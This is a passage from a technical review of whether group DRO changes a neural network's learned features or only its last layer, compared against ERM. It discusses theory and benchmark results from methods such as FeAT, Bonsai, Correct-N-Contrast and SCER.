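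The theorem assumes a linear activation function and a fixed second layer, so the whole network is a linear function of its input. In such a network, the same number measures how well the network has learned a feature and how much weight it gives that feature. This limits the theorem's relevance to the dispute over group DRO, which is about separating the two. The authors also analyze nonlinear activations and acknowledge that their theory covers only the strength of the correlations, not other factors such as how difficult a feature is to learn. Still, the theory suggests that ERM's features might be inadequate when the core feature is much less predictive than the spurious one and training is short, because the network may barely have learned the core feature.

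### An invariance penalty can't start from nothing

Chen and colleagues then asked whether a more robust objective would learn what ERM misses. They studied IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization, which adds a penalty for each domain. Imagine multiplying all of the network's outputs in a domain by a number w. If the outputs are already as good as rescaling can make them, a small change in w around 1 has almost no effect on the loss. IRMv1 penalizes the square of that effect:

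average loss + λ · Σ over domains of (slope of the domain's loss at w = 1)².

A network that relies on the spurious feature is penalized because it tends to be overconfident in one domain and underconfident in another. But a network that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, because multiplying zero by w changes nothing. With a large enough λ and small random starting weights, training provably moves toward this zero solution, so the penalty almost disappears and the network learns neither feature.

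IRMv1 therefore depends on ERM to learn the features first. If ERM has fully learned both the core and the spurious feature, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. If ERM has learned the spurious feature well but barely learned the core feature, the next step weakens the core feature further. These results describe only a single IRMv1 step and don't cover group DRO.

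They do match earlier experiments. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) trained small networks on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of colored handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test data. When training started from random weights, nine robust methods, including IRMv1, failed at every penalty strength tested. Training with ERM first helped, but the results varied erratically with the length of the ERM training.

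For IRMv1, the evidence supports the first claim, that poor ERM features can hold a classifier back. It counts against the second, because IRMv1 mainly selects among features that ERM has already learned.

### Groups made from the network's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when a robust loss must have found something new. Divide the training data into subsets, and let C_i(Φ, w) be the average loss on subset i with features Φ and last layer w. First freeze the features and find the last layer that does best on its worst subset:

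R_frozen = min over w of max over i of C_i(Φ, w).

Then solve the same problem while also training the features:

R_trained = min over w and Φ of max over i of C_i(Φ, w).

If R_trained is lower than R_frozen, the new features contain something useful that the old ones lacked, since no last layer on the old features could do as well. (This is a statement about training loss, which a network can also lower by memorizing examples, so in practice the authors stop training when validation results get worse.)

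The condition also suggests why the network learns few new features from the usual groups. On Waterbirds, ERM's features already do well on all four groups once they have a suitable last layer, so R_frozen is low from the start and better features can improve on it only slightly. Forcing the network to learn new features requires subsets on which the old features do badly however the last layer weights them. Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the data into the examples that the current network gets right and those it gets wrong.

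ColoredMNIST shows how much the choice of subsets matters. A network that classifies by color is right on 90% of one training domain and 80% of the other, whereas one that classifies by shape can't exceed 75% on either, so training for the worst domain still favors color. If the data is instead split by whether the color-based network was right, predictions from color are always right on one subset and always wrong on the other. Predictions from shape are right 75% of the time on both, so a network has to use shape to do reasonably well on both subsets.

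Groups defined by label and color would separate these examples equally well. But splitting by the network's mistakes requires no group labels, and the split can change as the mistakes change. Splitting this way doesn't guarantee new features, because if shape is already decodable, a new last layer is enough to do well on both subsets.

Chen and colleagues built their own method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), on this idea. It goes as follows:

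1. Train the network with ERM, then sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Attach a new last layer with random weights.
3. Train the features and the new last layer to reduce the highest loss among the full training set and the sets of past mistakes. At the same time, keep the loss low on the examples that earlier rounds got right, using the last layers from those rounds.
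4. Sort the examples again and repeat, until a new round stops finding useful features or damages the old ones too much.
5. Average the last layers from all the rounds.

The second part of step 3 is meant to stop the network from discarding old features as it learns new ones. To save memory, the experiments use a lighter version that keeps only the latest set of mistakes and the latest set of successes. The pseudocode for this version therefore takes the maximum over only one set of mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the results comes from DRO and how much from extra training on mistakes.

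### What FeAT gained

On ColoredMNIST, FeAT seems to switch between features. Test accuracy was 11.1% after the first round, 70.6% after the second and 10.1% after a third, which suggests the network used color, then shape, then color again. The method's stopping rule ended training after the second round.

The team then froze the features and trained only a last layer with various robust methods. With IRMv1, accuracy was 59.8% on ERM's features and 70.6% on FeAT's, which is close to the 72.0% of a network trained without color. With V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, accuracy was 66.0% on ERM's features and 70.8% on FeAT's. Zhang and colleagues report that group DRO performs much like V-REx on this dataset. FeAT also led in a second version of the dataset, where shape predicts the label better than color, with 82.3% against 73.8% for IRMv1.

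Both sets of features were frozen and got the same treatment, so they must differ in some way. But the last layers were trained on data in which color still predicted the label, and they were not refit on balanced data. FeAT's features may contain more information about shape, or they may only make that information easier for IRMv1 to find. The gain therefore doesn't establish that the core feature is more decodable.

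The comparison on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data, does include a refit. Chen and colleagues used CivilComments, FMOW and four other WILDS datasets. In those four, models predict whether a tissue image from a new hospital contains a tumor (Camelyon17), which animal a camera has photographed (iWildCam), how many stars a reviewer gave (Amazon), and which genetic treatment some cells received (RxRx1). The next table compares ERM's and FeAT's features, first as the starting point for group DRO and then after a last-layer refit. The figures are average accuracy for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, worst-group accuracy for CivilComments and FMOW, an F1 score for iWildCam, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile for Amazon.

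| Dataset | Group DRO from ERM | Group DRO from FeAT | Refit of ERM | Refit of FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 76.09 | 80.41 | 95.14 | 95.28 |
| CivilComments | 69.50 | 71.29 | 77.34 | 77.34 |
| FMOW | 33.03 | 33.55 | 41.96 | 43.54 |
| iWildCam | 28.51 | 28.38 | 23.15 | 23.54 |
| Amazon | 52.00 | 52.58 | 48.00 | 49.33 |
| RxRx1 | 29.99 | 29.99 | no result | no result |

Group DRO did better with FeAT's features by 4.3 points on Camelyon17 and 1.8 points on CivilComments, and about the same on the other four datasets. After the refit, FeAT led by 0 to 1.6 points. Its largest lead, on FMOW, is smaller than the standard deviation of the ERM result (1.9 points). On Amazon, where each test reviewer has 75 reviews, a lead of 1.33 points means one more correctly classified review for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

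The contrast is clearest on CivilComments. When the team continued with ordinary training instead of group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 55.5% starting from ERM's features and 68.1% starting from FeAT's. FeAT's 12.6-point lead disappeared after the refit, much as group DRO's lead over ERM did in the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues.

The refits on the other datasets are harder to interpret. For Camelyon17, the team fitted the last layer to a random part of the pooled training and test data because the dataset has no suitable validation set. For iWildCam and Amazon, they used validation and test data and had to write a new fitting procedure because the original did not converge. The refitted networks on these two datasets did worse than ordinary ones, so the results probably understate what both sets of features can do. On RxRx1, neither procedure converged.

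These results suggest that FeAT makes useful features easier to find for a last layer trained on skewed data. They are weaker evidence for the authors' view that FeAT learns the core features best. FeAT is never behind ERM after the refit, but the margins are too small to show much more than a tie.

### Collecting features from several networks

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Rich Feature Construction (also known as Bonsai), trains a new network from random weights in each round, using DRO on the subsets that earlier networks got right and wrong. A final network with one set of features and several last layers then learns to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier networks, so its features have to contain what each one learned.

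On Camelyon17, frozen ERM features reached 69.6% accuracy at the new hospital when robust methods trained the last layer. Frozen features from two rounds of Bonsai reached 78.2% with an ordinary last layer, and accuracy varied much less between runs. The networks from the two rounds had reached only 66.6% and 73.2% separately, so combining their features evidently helped. Adding a third round lowered the combined result to 72.9%. The authors disagreed with Rosenfeld and colleagues, concluding that ERM's features are not rich enough for this task.

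However, they trained every last layer on the original hospitals, without a balanced refit, so the gain can't be attributed to what the features contain. When Chen and colleagues refitted both on data that included the new hospital, ERM's features reached 95.14% and Bonsai's 95.17%. ERM had apparently learned features that work at the new hospital, but the old hospitals' data weren't enough to identify them. Chen and colleagues' version of Bonsai may have been worse than the original, though, since it did no better than ERM even without a refit (74.0% against 74.3%).

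Bonsai may still help someone who has no data from the new hospital. Methods that learn mainly from an earlier network's mistakes may also find a second feature that isn't the core feature, a risk Bonsai avoids. One such method, PI, scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST but 51.0% on a version in which shape is more predictive than color. Six robust methods using frozen Bonsai features scored between 71.9% and 84.0% on that version.

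### Removing the background from the features

Some methods directly train the representation to depend less on the spurious feature. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) first trains an ERM network and uses its predictions to guess the spurious feature. It then trains a second network with a loss that combines a contrastive term with the ordinary classification loss. For a waterbird on water, the contrastive term encourages features similar to those of a waterbird that the ERM network classified as a landbird, which is probably on land. It also encourages features different from those of a landbird that the ERM network classified as a waterbird, which is probably on water.

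The authors justify the method with a bound. Take two groups with the same label, such as waterbirds on land and on water, and call the average distance between their feature vectors the alignment loss. For each label, they proved that

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C · (alignment loss) + sampling error,

where B limits the size of the last layer's weights and C limits how fast the classification loss can change. Bringing the groups together therefore limits how much worse the network can do on one than on the other. But it isn't the only way to do that. The classifier b + 0.5s gets waterbirds right on both backgrounds although their features differ in s.

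Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% with ERM to 88.5% on Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 88.8% on CelebA, without any group labels for the training data. Group DRO, which uses those labels, reached 89.9% and 88.9%. The main results include no balanced refit of ERM, so this gain can't be attributed to the features either.

The authors did measure the representations, and their figures suggest what changed. They compared their method with ordinary contrastive learning, which chooses its comparisons by label alone and reached only 62.3% on Waterbirds. The estimated information about the label was almost the same in both representations, 3.56 and 3.59 on the paper's scale. The information about the background was 0.02 with their method and 4.84 without it. So the method seems to have removed the background from the features without adding much about the bird. (The label figures are only a rough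 guide, because where background and label are correlated, information about one is also information about the other.)

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty to group DRO itself. Their method, SCER, computes the average feature vector of each group. The difference between groups with the same label but different backgrounds gives a spurious direction, Δ_spur. The difference between groups with the same background but different labels gives a core direction, Δ_core. Let β be the last layer's weights, and let T(Δ) = β · Δ / ‖β‖_Σ, where the denominator measures how much the classifier's score varies across examples. Training then minimizes

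group DRO loss + λ₁ · T(Δ_spur) − λ₂ · T(Δ_core).

The derivation uses a simplified model in which the features of each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the minority groups are almost absent from training. In the usual case, the error rate on the worst group is Φ(½T(Δ_spur) − ½T(Δ_core)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If T(Δ_core) is 2 and T(Δ_spur) is 1, the error is about 31%. Reducing T(Δ_spur) to zero lowers it to about 16%.

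This penalty can fall without any change in the features, because T(Δ_spur) also falls if the last layer turns away from the spurious direction. A refit would therefore be especially useful here, but the authors refitted only ERM. The table gives their worst-group accuracies, including some for MetaShift, a set of photos of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Dataset | Group DRO | ERM, refit | SCER, as trained |
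|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 68.5 | 76.8 |

On the three image datasets, SCER beat refitted ERM by at most 1.3 points. Its large lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is mostly due to a weak baseline. A second comparison used the setup of Izmailov and colleagues and their results for group DRO with early stopping. In that comparison, SCER led group DRO by 1.0 point on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA, 4.4 on MultiNLI and 2.5 on CivilComments.

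On the text dataset MultiNLI, SCER beat refitted ERM by 8.3 points, but that refit was unusually poor. Izmailov and colleagues got 72.6% from their refit, and SCER reached 77.9% in their setup, which is still 5.3 points higher. SCER may well have learned better features for this task. However, its last layer also learned from the full training set, and without a refit on SCER's own features, we can't attribute the gain to those features.

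Plots of the Waterbirds features suggest the same kind of change as in Correct-N-Contrast. With SCER, birds of one type formed a single cluster regardless of background, while with group DRO they remained partly separated by background. Park and colleagues take this as a sign of better features. The separation that remained with group DRO also suggests that plain group DRO leaves much of the spurious information in the representation, as one would expect under the last-layer view.

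### Group DRO in speech pretraining

All of these methods train on labeled data. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead applies group DRO to pretraining on speech without transcripts. The pretraining method, BEST-RQ, hides parts of a recording and trains a network to predict a code for each hidden part. The codes come from a fixed table of random vectors, called a codebook, and some codebooks lead to better training than others.

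Khan and colleagues used four codebooks and treated each one as a group, so their groups are four prediction tasks on the same recordings rather than four subsets of the data. They also added a penalty of strength λ that keeps the group weights close to equal. After pretraining on about 8,100 hours of speech in five languages, they replaced the top layer and trained the network on transcribed speech in each language separately. The table shows the share of words the network got wrong, averaged over the languages.

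| Pretraining | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4% |
| One codebook | 9.3% |
| Four codebooks, equal weights | 8.9% |
| Four codebooks, group DRO without the penalty (λ = 0) | 9.1% |
| Four codebooks, group DRO with λ = 0.5 | 8.6% |
| Four codebooks, group DRO with λ = 1 | 8.4% |
| Four codebooks, group DRO with λ = 1.5 | 8.6% |

Group DRO helped only with the penalty. Without the penalty, all the weight went to the hardest codebook, and the result was slightly worse than with equal weights. With it, the weights stayed close to equal. In the paper's example step, they ranged from 23% to 28%. With λ = 1, about half of the total gain over equal weights came from Portuguese, the language with the least data, where the error rate fell from 18.9% to 17.7%. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

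Unlike the other experiments, this one leaves the layers that predicted the codes out of the final system, so group DRO can't have helped by improving their weights. Any real gain must have come through the rest of the network, which makes this the most direct evidence that a form of group DRO can improve what a network learns. But training on the transcripts could change the whole network, and nobody compared the pretrained features while they were frozen. Group DRO may only have provided a better starting point for that training, without making the pretrained features themselves more useful. The task also had no spurious feature or minority group, so the result may not carry over to problems like Waterbirds.

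## Why reweighting the loss may leave the features nearly unchanged

In the comparisons so far, group DRO's features are usually about as good as ERM's after a refit, but these results don't explain why. Group DRO trains every layer, so it could in principle change the features throughout the network. Theoretical work offers several reasons they might stay much the same, though each depends on assumptions that the benchmark experiments only partly meet.

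### A large gain from fixed features

A two-feature example shows how much the last layer can do alone. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is c = y + z, where z is standard normal noise, so c usually has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature s equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The classifier predicts the sign of w_c · c + w_s · s. Training can change only the two weights, so the classifier is a last layer with no network beneath it.

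Ordinary least squares minimizes the average of (y − w_c · c − w_s · s)². Writing E for an average over the data and setting both derivatives to zero gives

E[c²] · w_c + E[cs] · w_s = E[yc]

E[cs] · w_c + E[s²] · w_s = E[ys].

Here E[c²] = 1 + 1 = 2, because the label and the noise each contribute 1, while E[s²] and E[yc] are both 1. E[ys] is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and so is E[cs], because the noise in c is unrelated to s. The equations become

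2w_c + 0.9w_s = 1

0.9w_c + w_s = 0.9.

Substituting w_s = 0.9 − 0.9w_c into the first equation leaves 1.19w_c = 0.19, so w_c ≈ 0.16 and w_s ≈ 0.76. A minority example, where s = −y, is classified correctly only if the core feature outweighs the spurious one. This requires the noise to favor the right label by more than 3.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.01%.

In balanced data, s agrees with y half the time, so E[ys] and E[cs] are both zero. The equations reduce to 2w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The classifier now uses only c, which has the right sign 84% of the time in every group.

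Minimizing the worst group's squared loss gives the same weights. By symmetry, the two majority groups share one loss and the two minority groups another:

L_maj = (1 − w_c − w_s)² + w_c²

L_min = (1 − w_c + w_s)² + w_c².

The larger of the two is (|1 − w_c| + |w_s|)² + w_c². Any nonzero w_s increases it, so w_s must be 0 at the minimum. The expression is then (1 − w_c)² + w_c², which is smallest at w_c = 0.5.

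| Training | w_c | w_s | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 95% correlation | 0.16 | 0.76 | nearly 100% | 0.01% | 0.03 | 2.57 |
| Balanced data, or worst-group loss | 0.5 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 84 points and average accuracy on the original data falls from 95% to 84%, even though c and s do not change. A large gain in worst-group accuracy from group DRO is therefore not evidence of better features. But a real network also trains the layers that produce c and s, and the example does not cover that training.

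### What a group weight does to a gradient

Write the network's score as f(x) = w · e(x; φ), where w is the last layer and φ stands for all the parameters of the feature extractor. By the chain rule, an example with weight q contributes this gradient on φ:

q · ℓ′(f(x), y) · J(x)ᵀw.

ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, and J(x) contains the derivative of each feature with respect to each parameter. The weight q is a single number. If balanced sampling makes a waterbird on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land, that image pulls 62 times as hard on the features, but in the same direction as before. Reweighting can't push the features in a direction to which no training example contributes. A penalty like the one in SCER can, because it adds a term of its own.

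Reweighting may still change the features noticeably, because training follows the weighted sum of the examples' pulls on the parameters. Suppose w_c and w_s both start at zero in the two-feature example. The average majority example then pulls (w_c, w_s) in the direction (1, 1), and the average minority example in the direction (1, −1). With 95% majority examples the total is (1, 0.9), while with equal group weights it is (1, 0). If w_c and w_s described how strongly the earlier layers pass on each feature, balancing would initially keep the network from strengthening the spurious feature at all. After the first step, the two networks also have different parameters, so the same image may pull them in different directions.

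The slope ℓ′ matters more late in training. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y · f)), its size is 1/(1 + exp(y · f)), where y · f is the margin by which the network gets the example right. This size is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10. A weight of 62 raises the second value only to 0.0028, which is less than 1% of the value for an example with a margin of 0 and a weight of 1.

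Once a large network fits every training example well, all the group losses are close to zero, so the group weights have little effect on training. Group DRO's weights also barely change, because the multiplier exp(η · L_g) is close to 1 for every group.

### Theorems about where training ends

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument precise. It defines generalized reweighting as any procedure that minimizes a weighted average of the example losses, with weights that may change at every step. This definition covers ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO.

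The simplest result concerns a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the points that training can reach this way fits every label.

For instance, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with target 1, and the parameters start at zero. The parameters then always have the form a · (1, 0, 1) + b · (0, 1, 1). Fitting both targets requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so a and b must both be 1/3. Weighting one example a hundred times as heavily changes only the path the parameters take to this solution.

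Training reaches this point if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a constant above zero. In a test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

To extend the result to neural networks, Zhai and colleagues assumed that every layer is extremely wide. Such a network barely moves from its starting parameters θ₀, so a linear approximation describes it well throughout training:

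f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀).

A linearized network is a linear model whose features are the original network's gradients at initialization, which stay fixed during training. For fully connected networks with squared loss, the long-run difference between a reweighted network's prediction and ERM's provably shrinks to zero as the width grows, at least as fast as width^(−1/4).

Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss or a similar loss, which never reaches zero, so the parameters of a linear model keep growing. But their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far from the decision boundary as possible. The example weights again don't affect this limit. For large margins the loss is about exp(−margin), so multiplying it by q has the same effect as reducing the margin by log q. Multiplying it by 62 is equivalent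 to reducing the margin by a constant 4.1, which becomes negligible as the margins grow.

The effect of reweighting depends on the shape of the loss. Zhai and colleagues point to a proposed alternative that falls as a power of the margin, 1/margin^α. Multiplying that loss by q is like dividing the margin by q^(1/α). This effect doesn't fade, and with this loss reweighting does influence the end point for linear classifiers.

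The logistic result doesn't carry over to unregularized wide networks, because their parameters keep growing until the linear approximation fails. An ℓ2 penalty on the distance from the starting parameters keeps the approximation valid, but reweighting helps only if the penalty is strong. With squared loss, if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by an amount of order √ε. With logistic loss, if a network still fits its training data almost perfectly, it agrees with the max-margin classifier wherever that classifier is confident enough. On the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 left all three methods at the same point, while a penalty of 10 separated them and kept the training loss above zero.

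This agrees with the original group DRO experiments, in which the method beat ERM on CelebA only with strong regularization or early stopping.

### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

These theorems show that the weights stop mattering, but they don't explain why the solution that different weights all lead to is so bad for minority groups. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied this by weighting all groups equally and varying the size of the model.

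Among ResNet-10 networks of different widths trained on CelebA, the narrowest classified 87.6% of its worst training group correctly and 74.4% of its worst test group. Wide networks that fitted every training image classified less than 40% of their worst test group correctly, although their average accuracy was higher.

For Waterbirds, the team passed the images through a frozen, pretrained network, multiplied the features by a random matrix, and trained only a logistic regression on the result. With 90 random features, worst-group accuracy was 73.4%. With enough random features to fit all the training data, it was at most 57.6%. A larger set of random features should contain at least as much information about the bird as a smaller one, so the drop must come mainly from how the last layer, the logistic regression, weights the features.

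The proposed explanation is that a large model can memorize a training example by using details that no other example shares. A model that relies on the spurious feature s has to memorize the minority examples, which s gets wrong, while one that relies on the core feature c has to memorize every example, in any group, for which c is too noisy. In the two-feature example, the sign of s is wrong for 5% of the data and the sign of c for 16%, so by a rough count relying on s requires about a third as much memorization.

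Maximizing the margin favors classifiers that memorize fewer examples. The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among all linear classifiers that fit the data with a margin of at least 1, and each memorized example adds to that sum. In a simplified linear model, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a classifier using only the spurious feature can keep the sum below a constant plus a multiple of n_min, the number of minority examples. For a classifier using only the core feature, the sum is at least some multiple of n, the total number of examples. When minority examples are rare enough, the max-margin classifier therefore relies on the spurious feature. Giving those examples more weight in the loss doesn't help, because the number of examples to memorize stays the same.

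They also constructed an extreme case in which at most one example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group. A sufficiently large model then misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a model with no capacity to memorize can keep that error below a quarter. In simulations, increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the groups were unequal enough and the spurious feature was clear enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models had lower worst-group error.

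That suggests removing majority examples instead of giving them less weight. Subsampling to equal group sizes reduces the number of majority examples that a core-feature classifier would have to memorize, so it changes the max-margin solution. Subsampling also falls outside the theorems of Zhai and colleagues, which require positive weights. *Contextures* (2025), which restates their result, points out that this requirement rules out deleting any training example.

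In the experiments, subsampling reversed the effect of model size, so that larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. A large CelebA network trained on 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group. Of the networks trained with reweighting on all the data, the narrowest did best on the worst group, with 74.4%. Their average accuracies were nearly the same (88.9% and 88.7%).

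The same reasoning may help explain why a last-layer refit works so well. The new last layer has enough weights to memorize its training images, but because the subsets are balanced, memorizing the minority examples is no easier than memorizing the rest.

### Reweighting and early stopping

If the weights change the path of training but not the solution it converges to, a network whose training stops early may still benefit from them. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes this for class imbalance, where some labels are rare. It doesn't study group imbalance, and its model contains no spurious feature.

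The model gives each training image its own feature vector and trains these vectors directly, together with the last layer, under squared loss. Half the classes are common and half are rare, and each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one. The network then has to learn three kinds of distinction: among common classes, between common and rare classes, and among rare classes.

With ERM, it learns them in that order. Starting from very small parameters, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. The authors then weighted each class by the inverse square root of its frequency, which reduces the ratio to

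√2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1).

For R = 10, the last distinction takes about 3.2 times as long to learn as the first under ERM, and 1.13 times as long with reweighting. For R = 100, the ratios are 10 and 1.29. With reweighting, the ratio never exceeds √2. Both methods still reach the same final scores.

A small experiment on handwritten digits showed the same order. Two digits had 100 training images each, and two had 10 each. A convolutional network trained with ERM could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other by step 183. With reweighting, the network made balanced progress on all of them by step 70. The timing depended on which digits were rare, but reweighting sped up the learning of rare digits in every combination tested.

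The features change in this model, unlike in the wide-network theory. Partway through training, reweighted features can already separate classes that ERM's features can't, so an early refit might favor reweighting. It is unclear whether this happens with spurious correlations, because class balancing leaves a spurious correlation intact. The model also ties each feature vector to an individual training image, so it can't be used to predict how a network would treat new images. Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM's refit accuracy was near its best within five passes through the data, so any delay in learning the core feature was probably short in their pretrained networks.

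### How much the theory explains

The theorems account well for group DRO's failures. A network that fits all its training data should reach much the same solution with group DRO as with ERM. This happened in the original CelebA experiments and in Izmailov and colleagues' Waterbirds runs without early stopping. The theorems fit their CelebA runs less well, since group DRO still finished about 22 points above ERM. But the theorems don't strictly apply to real training, which stops after a finite time and often includes some weight decay.

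The theorems don't explain the main finding about group DRO's successes, which is that early-stopped group DRO has a large lead over ERM on several benchmarks and loses nearly all of it after the refit. They predict that the two networks behave alike as a whole, so there would be no lead to explain. The wide-network theory also can't show why the learned features are equally good, because it assumes that features hardly change during training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results of this kind may not transfer to ordinary networks and that early stopping can help on some easier tasks, so their title is broader than what they proved.

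The two-feature example and the gradient formula together suggest a plausible explanation for the successes. If the network's features already separate the bird from the background, moving last-layer weight from the background to the bird quickly lowers the worst group's loss. Once every group has a low loss, ℓ′ is small for most examples, so the gradient does little to change the features. Zhang and colleagues' condition for learning new features has the same implication. This explanation fits the benchmark results, but none of these theorems establishes that deep networks train this way.

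If the account is right, reweighting should change the features more when ERM has learned the core feature poorly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) provide a theoretical case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on whether two binary inputs are equal, which no linear function of the inputs can compute. A third input, the spurious feature, agrees with the label for all but a fraction λ of examples. They trained both layers of a two-layer network on a stream of new examples, without assuming that the features stay near their starting values.

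The network learns the spurious feature first, and that feature's strength grows exponentially. The majority examples then have large margins, where the slope of the loss is small, so little gradient remains to develop the core feature. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the minority examples tends to zero, even when there is about enough data to learn the core feature without the spurious one present.

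When λ = 1/2 the correlation disappears, and earlier work had shown that such a network learns the core feature. Giving the two kinds of example equal total weight would produce the same gradients, on average, as balanced data, so in this setting reweighting should change the features a great deal. The examples are also always new, so the network never memorizes them all. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that even when λ stays constant, the network eventually learns the core feature too, in separate neurons from the spurious one. A new last layer could then presumably favor the neurons that encode the core feature.

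Group DRO may also have changed the features on the small datasets where Delzer and Bender found that it outperformed the refit. Both methods had the same number of minority examples there, so extra minority data can't explain the advantage.

### Direct comparisons of the features

Refit accuracy measures how useful the features are for predicting the label, and two quite different representations could score the same. Few studies compare the features of ERM and group DRO in other ways. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) comes closest, with a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA. They froze each network's features and trained a new last layer on the original skewed data, so the correlation between blond hair and gender remained.

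| Worst-group accuracy or decodability | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 43.9% | 86.3% |
| New last layer, trained on skewed data | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| Whole network after 30 more epochs of ERM | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier for gender | 93.2% | 92.5% |

Group DRO's advantage almost disappeared with the new last layer. Its features did not make hair color noticeably easier for an ordinary classifier to use, and gender was almost as decodable as before. For eleven other attributes, such as black hair and lipstick, linear classifiers on the two sets of features also had accuracies within a point of each other.

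The test can detect a change in the features. Deng and colleagues added a penalty to group DRO that pulls together the average feature vectors of men and women with the same hair color. With the new last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.7% to 64.1%, and accuracy in predicting gender fell to 72.2%.

These results are the best direct support for the idea that group DRO leaves the features nearly unchanged, but the accuracy of an attribute classifier depends partly on how common the attribute is, so similar accuracies can hide differences. The paper also cautions that its results are not evidence that reweighting leaves representations unchanged. In UrbanCars, a dataset that pairs cars with typical backgrounds and objects, it measures how closely the direction separating the labels lines up with the direction separating the backgrounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was 0.217 for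 ERM and 0.044 for group DRO, so group DRO does seem to have rearranged the features there. However, this measure is hard to interpret because it also reflects how often each label occurs with each background.

An earlier experiment is consistent with the refit results. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) learned Waterbirds features with ERM or group DRO, then retrained the classifier on separate data. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% with ERM's features and 88.6% with group DRO's.

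Both studies examined only the features that reach the last layer. No published work appears to compare ERM and group DRO layer by layer, so group DRO may change the earlier layers in ways that barely affect the final features.

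## What accuracy after a last-layer refit measures

Most of the evidence about group DRO's features comes from refit accuracy, so the last-layer view depends on what this number can show. The usual argument has three premises:

1. For any set of features, a refit on balanced data finds a linear classifier close to the best one.
2. The benchmarks are sensitive enough to show a difference between good features and better ones.
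3. Features are better only if a linear classifier can predict the label from them more accurately.

If all three hold, ERM and group DRO must have learned about equally good features, because their refit accuracies are nearly the same. The evidence for the first two is fairly good if we give little weight to differences of a point or two. The third is more doubtful, since features can differ in useful ways that don't affect accuracy after a balanced refit.

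### How good a classifier the refit finds

The refit clearly missed the best linear classifier on CivilComments, where it lowered group DRO's accuracy.

Another check uses whitening, which rotates and rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening is reversible, so every linear classifier on the whitened features is equivalent to one on the original features. If whitening improves a refit, the original refit must have missed a better classifier. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, found such an improvement on Waterbirds, but no significant one on CelebA or MultiNLI. Their Waterbirds validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land, which leaves 52 images in a balanced subset, compared with 532 in the usual setup. The usual Waterbirds refit is therefore probably closer to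 the best classifier than theirs was.

Equal group sizes may not be ideal either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, because the best mix for that dataset contains more examples from the majority groups. On CelebA, discarding examples from the larger groups consistently gave a better refit than giving the smaller groups more weight.

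These errors matter for the comparison only if they affect ERM and group DRO differently. Nobody has shown that they affect both equally, so a lead of about a point for either method could come from the refit itself.

### Whether the benchmarks could show a difference

Refit accuracy varies a good deal when something other than the training objective changes. Izmailov and colleagues trained four language networks on MultiNLI with ERM and refitted the last layer of each.

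| Network | Base accuracy | Refit accuracy |
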